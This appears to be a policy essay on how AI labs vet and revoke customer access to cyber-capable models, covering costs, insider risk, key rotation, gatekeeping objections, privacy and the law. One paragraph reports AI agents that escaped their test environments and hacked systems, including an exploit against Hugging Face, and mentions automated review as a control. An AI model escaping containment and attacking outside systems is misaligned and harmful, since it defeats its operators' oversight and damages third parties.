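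At OpenAI, an individual who turns off the required security settings or no longer has a qualifying key can lose approval, and must pass the ID check again to regain it. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its discretion if it sees a breach of its policies, and can remove a customer for serving outside customers without approval. In the developer Console, an organization that exceeds its user limit for one of the two higher tiers loses access to the programme in every workspace until it is back under the limit.

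OpenAI has also removed customers because of its own mistake, which supports the forum complaints about lost Blue access. It apologised for a technical issue in its verification process and told the affected users to reapply, without promising approval. The faulty process may also have admitted some people it should have refused, which would be worse. OpenAI hasn't said how many accounts were involved.

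The labs explain on their programme pages how customers can lose access, but they don't report how many have lost it for misuse or describe any leaks by admitted customers. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that the vetting works, because neither lab has to publish them on a help page. Google, by contrast, publishes the number of advertisers it suspends. A similar figure for these programmes, split between security lapses and misuse, would be more informative than a longer list of entry requirements.

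Unlike Taiwan's rules for advertisers, the labs' published rules mention no regular repeat checks. Security firms change owners and staff, so a check becomes less reliable over time.

### Twenty dollars and the size of the bill

Meta was quoted $20 per check. How much a similar cost would matter to an AI lab depends on what its customers spend. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes a typical bill, but Anthropic's prices allow a rough calculation.

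Suppose a security team sends Mythos 5.2 ten million tokens each working day and gets one million back. At $8 per million for input and $40 for output, it pays $120 a day, or $30,000 over 250 working days. A $20 check is less than 0.1% of the annual bill. A much more careful review that took 20 hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour would cost $2,000, or about 7%.

Costly vetting is less affordable than this suggests. The lab has to pay for computing out of the customer's bill, so if it keeps a tenth of the $30,000, the $2,000 review takes two-thirds of the first year's profit. Reviewing rejected applicants also costs money. If only one in three applicants passes, the lab spends $6,000 on reviews for each customer it admits. And the lab could never justify a $2,000 review of an independent researcher who spends $300 a year on commercial grounds alone.

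The tiers reflect this by giving individuals a cheap check and limited access, and organizations a longer review and more access. The $20 objection that Meta could reasonably raise about tiny advertisers is therefore weak for Red Team customers. It is stronger for ordinary API accounts, since a new OpenAI customer can start with a $5 purchase.

Expert time may be scarcer than money. If 5,000 organizations applied for Red Team Access, vetting each for 20 hours would take 100,000 hours, about a year's work for 50 people. Few people can tell a real penetration-testing report from a convincing fake, and those who can are in demand elsewhere.

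### Honest customers who are hacked, bribed or careless

Good vetting can make the average customer very trustworthy and still leave a serious risk. If all 200 Glasswing members each used the 25 places the top tier allows, 5,000 people would have access. If each person had a 0.1% chance a year of losing control of their account, taking a bribe or making a dangerous mistake, there would be about five such cases a year on average, and a 99.3% chance of at least one. Halving the number of users would halve the expected number of cases, which is a good argument for user limits.

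Verified advertising accounts are attractive to thieves, according to fraud fighters interviewed for the British regulator Ofcom, and an account verified for hacking work should be more so. The labs' account-security rules, including OpenAI's physical security keys, address this risk. For Defense Access, Anthropic makes customers replace API keys at least every seven days, so a key stolen at a random moment works for about three and a half days on average. From 15 December 2026 it will ban long-lived keys in that tier. OpenAI accepts GPT-6 Cyber requests only from approved internet addresses, so a thief with a key would also have to get into the customer's network.

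These controls don't stop a bribed employee, who has a valid key and works in an approved building. Background checks help a little. Monitoring probably helps more, because the employee has to ask the model for something outside their job.

Carelessness has no close equivalent in advertising. A bad ad does nothing until somebody clicks on it, while an AI agent with few restrictions can attack the wrong system by itself. OpenAI acknowledges that its models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misuse and from misalignment, meaning behaviour that neither OpenAI nor the customer intended. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) describes a summer of hacks by models that escaped their test environments, and says that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to be more cautious. In one of these incidents, OpenAI's models exploited the AI company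 Hugging Face, though OpenAI said in August that GPT-5.6 Cyber was not involved.

OpenAI advises customers to run the models in isolated environments and to have a second automated system review risky actions. In August it was "strongly encouraging" the automated review rather than requiring it. An escaped agent would mostly harm other people, so customers have too little reason to slow their work down for the review, and a requirement would be easier to defend than encouragement.

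### Objections to letting labs choose

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access gives the labs power over who succeeds in the security industry. A firm with Mythos can find flaws that a rival without it can't. CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners in Glasswing and also belong to OpenAI's partner programme, so the largest security companies got the best tools first. The labs also have a commercial interest in who gets access. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude Security, which competes with products from some of the firms that apply to it for access.

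Anthropic now partly addresses this by publishing entry requirements that any firm can read and prepare for. Glasswing had no such list. OpenAI's criterion about strengthening the ecosystem is harder to prepare for, or to dispute after a refusal.

It would be better to let an outside body decide. Google already relies partly on outsiders to vet online pharmacies and British financial advertisers, and Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might be the ideal home for large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body would not be selling a rival product, but it could be slow or dominated by the established firms it is meant to judge. The lab would still need the power to cut off a customer quickly.

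Small firms also complain that a penetration tester who works alone can't get the Red Team tier without an accreditation or similar proof of their own, because they can't show two certified testers and individuals can apply only for Defense Access. Many of the best independent researchers work alone. One person is easier to impersonate and has fewer colleagues to notice misconduct, which justifies extra checks or a cap on use but is a weaker reason for a complete ban.

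The objection to excluding countries is harder to answer. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak everywhere, and Anthropic reviews every application for its top tier with the US government. A hospital in an excluded country faces the same attackers as one in Ohio. It benefits when a Glasswing member fixes Linux or a web browser, because everyone gets the patch, but it gets no help with software written for its own use, which may have had much less scrutiny.

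Labs can reduce the harm of denying customers access to a model by sharing its results instead. Claude Security now runs on Mythos 5.2, so its customers can get Mythos's findings without using the model freely. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announced $35 million in credits for fixing open-source software. Sharing results suits a company that wants to know what to patch, but it's much less useful to researchers who need to try their own ideas.

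The third objection is about privacy. Security firms promise their clients confidentiality, and a lab that keeps their requests may hold descriptions of unfixed flaws, which would be valuable to thieves. Anthropic says it logs all human access to the data, deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases and doesn't train on it. It is also building a system that would run its automated checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Some customers who are already exempt from data retention can remain exempt.

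Giving up the records would make some misuse harder to detect. Anthropic caught the distillation campaigns by comparing accounts with one another. Automated checks on each customer's own storage could still catch one suspicious conversation, but it would be harder to notice the same person working through three different customers. Keeping records for a month seems a fair condition for access to the most dangerous abilities, but it is harder to justify for a company that only wants Claude to help sort security alerts.

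### What the law requires

No law appears to require AI labs to identify their API customers in general. Sanctions law bars American companies from dealing with certain people, which is a reason to screen customers, but it doesn't prescribe an ID check. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act mentions limiting API access to vetted users, but only as an example of a possible safety measure.

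The best-known proposals would instead apply to companies that rent out computing power. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued that the US government should make these companies keep records, report high-risk customers, and identify customers who rent enough power to train a frontier model. They reasoned that few companies can supply the enormous amount of computing this training needs, and that a provider can suspend a customer at any time. A government that controls only chip exports can't take back a chip it has allowed a company to buy. They wanted a threshold that the government could adjust, so that small customers would face no extra checks.

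The scheme was not designed to catch people who misuse a finished model. Asking an existing model for help with a cyberattack takes a tiny fraction of the computing needed to train one, so it would fall far below any sensible threshold.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have gone further in one respect, by requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, whatever they spent, and to make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used for malicious hacking. The rule covered services on which customers can run software of their choice, so it probably would not have applied to a plain model API, where customers can use only the lab's model.

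The rule appears never to have taken effect. It rested partly on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks rested on a separate order that Trump signed in 2021, so they kept their legal basis. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024, SB 1047, that would have imposed a similar duty on operators of large computing clusters, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

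The US government took its most forceful step in June 2026. Shortly after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government issued an export control directive to suspend access to them, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5*. Anthropic took down both models, including the version with safeguards that it had judged safe for everyone. It later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations with the government's approval, and Fable 5 returned to general sale.

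The directive gives labs a practical reason to identify their customers, though it created no general duty to do so. Export controls usually depend on who receives a technology and in which country. A lab that doesn't know this about its customers may have to cut off all of them to obey an order that covers only some. Anthropic could name the organizations that used Mythos because it had admitted them one at a time, but it could not have named the users of Fable.
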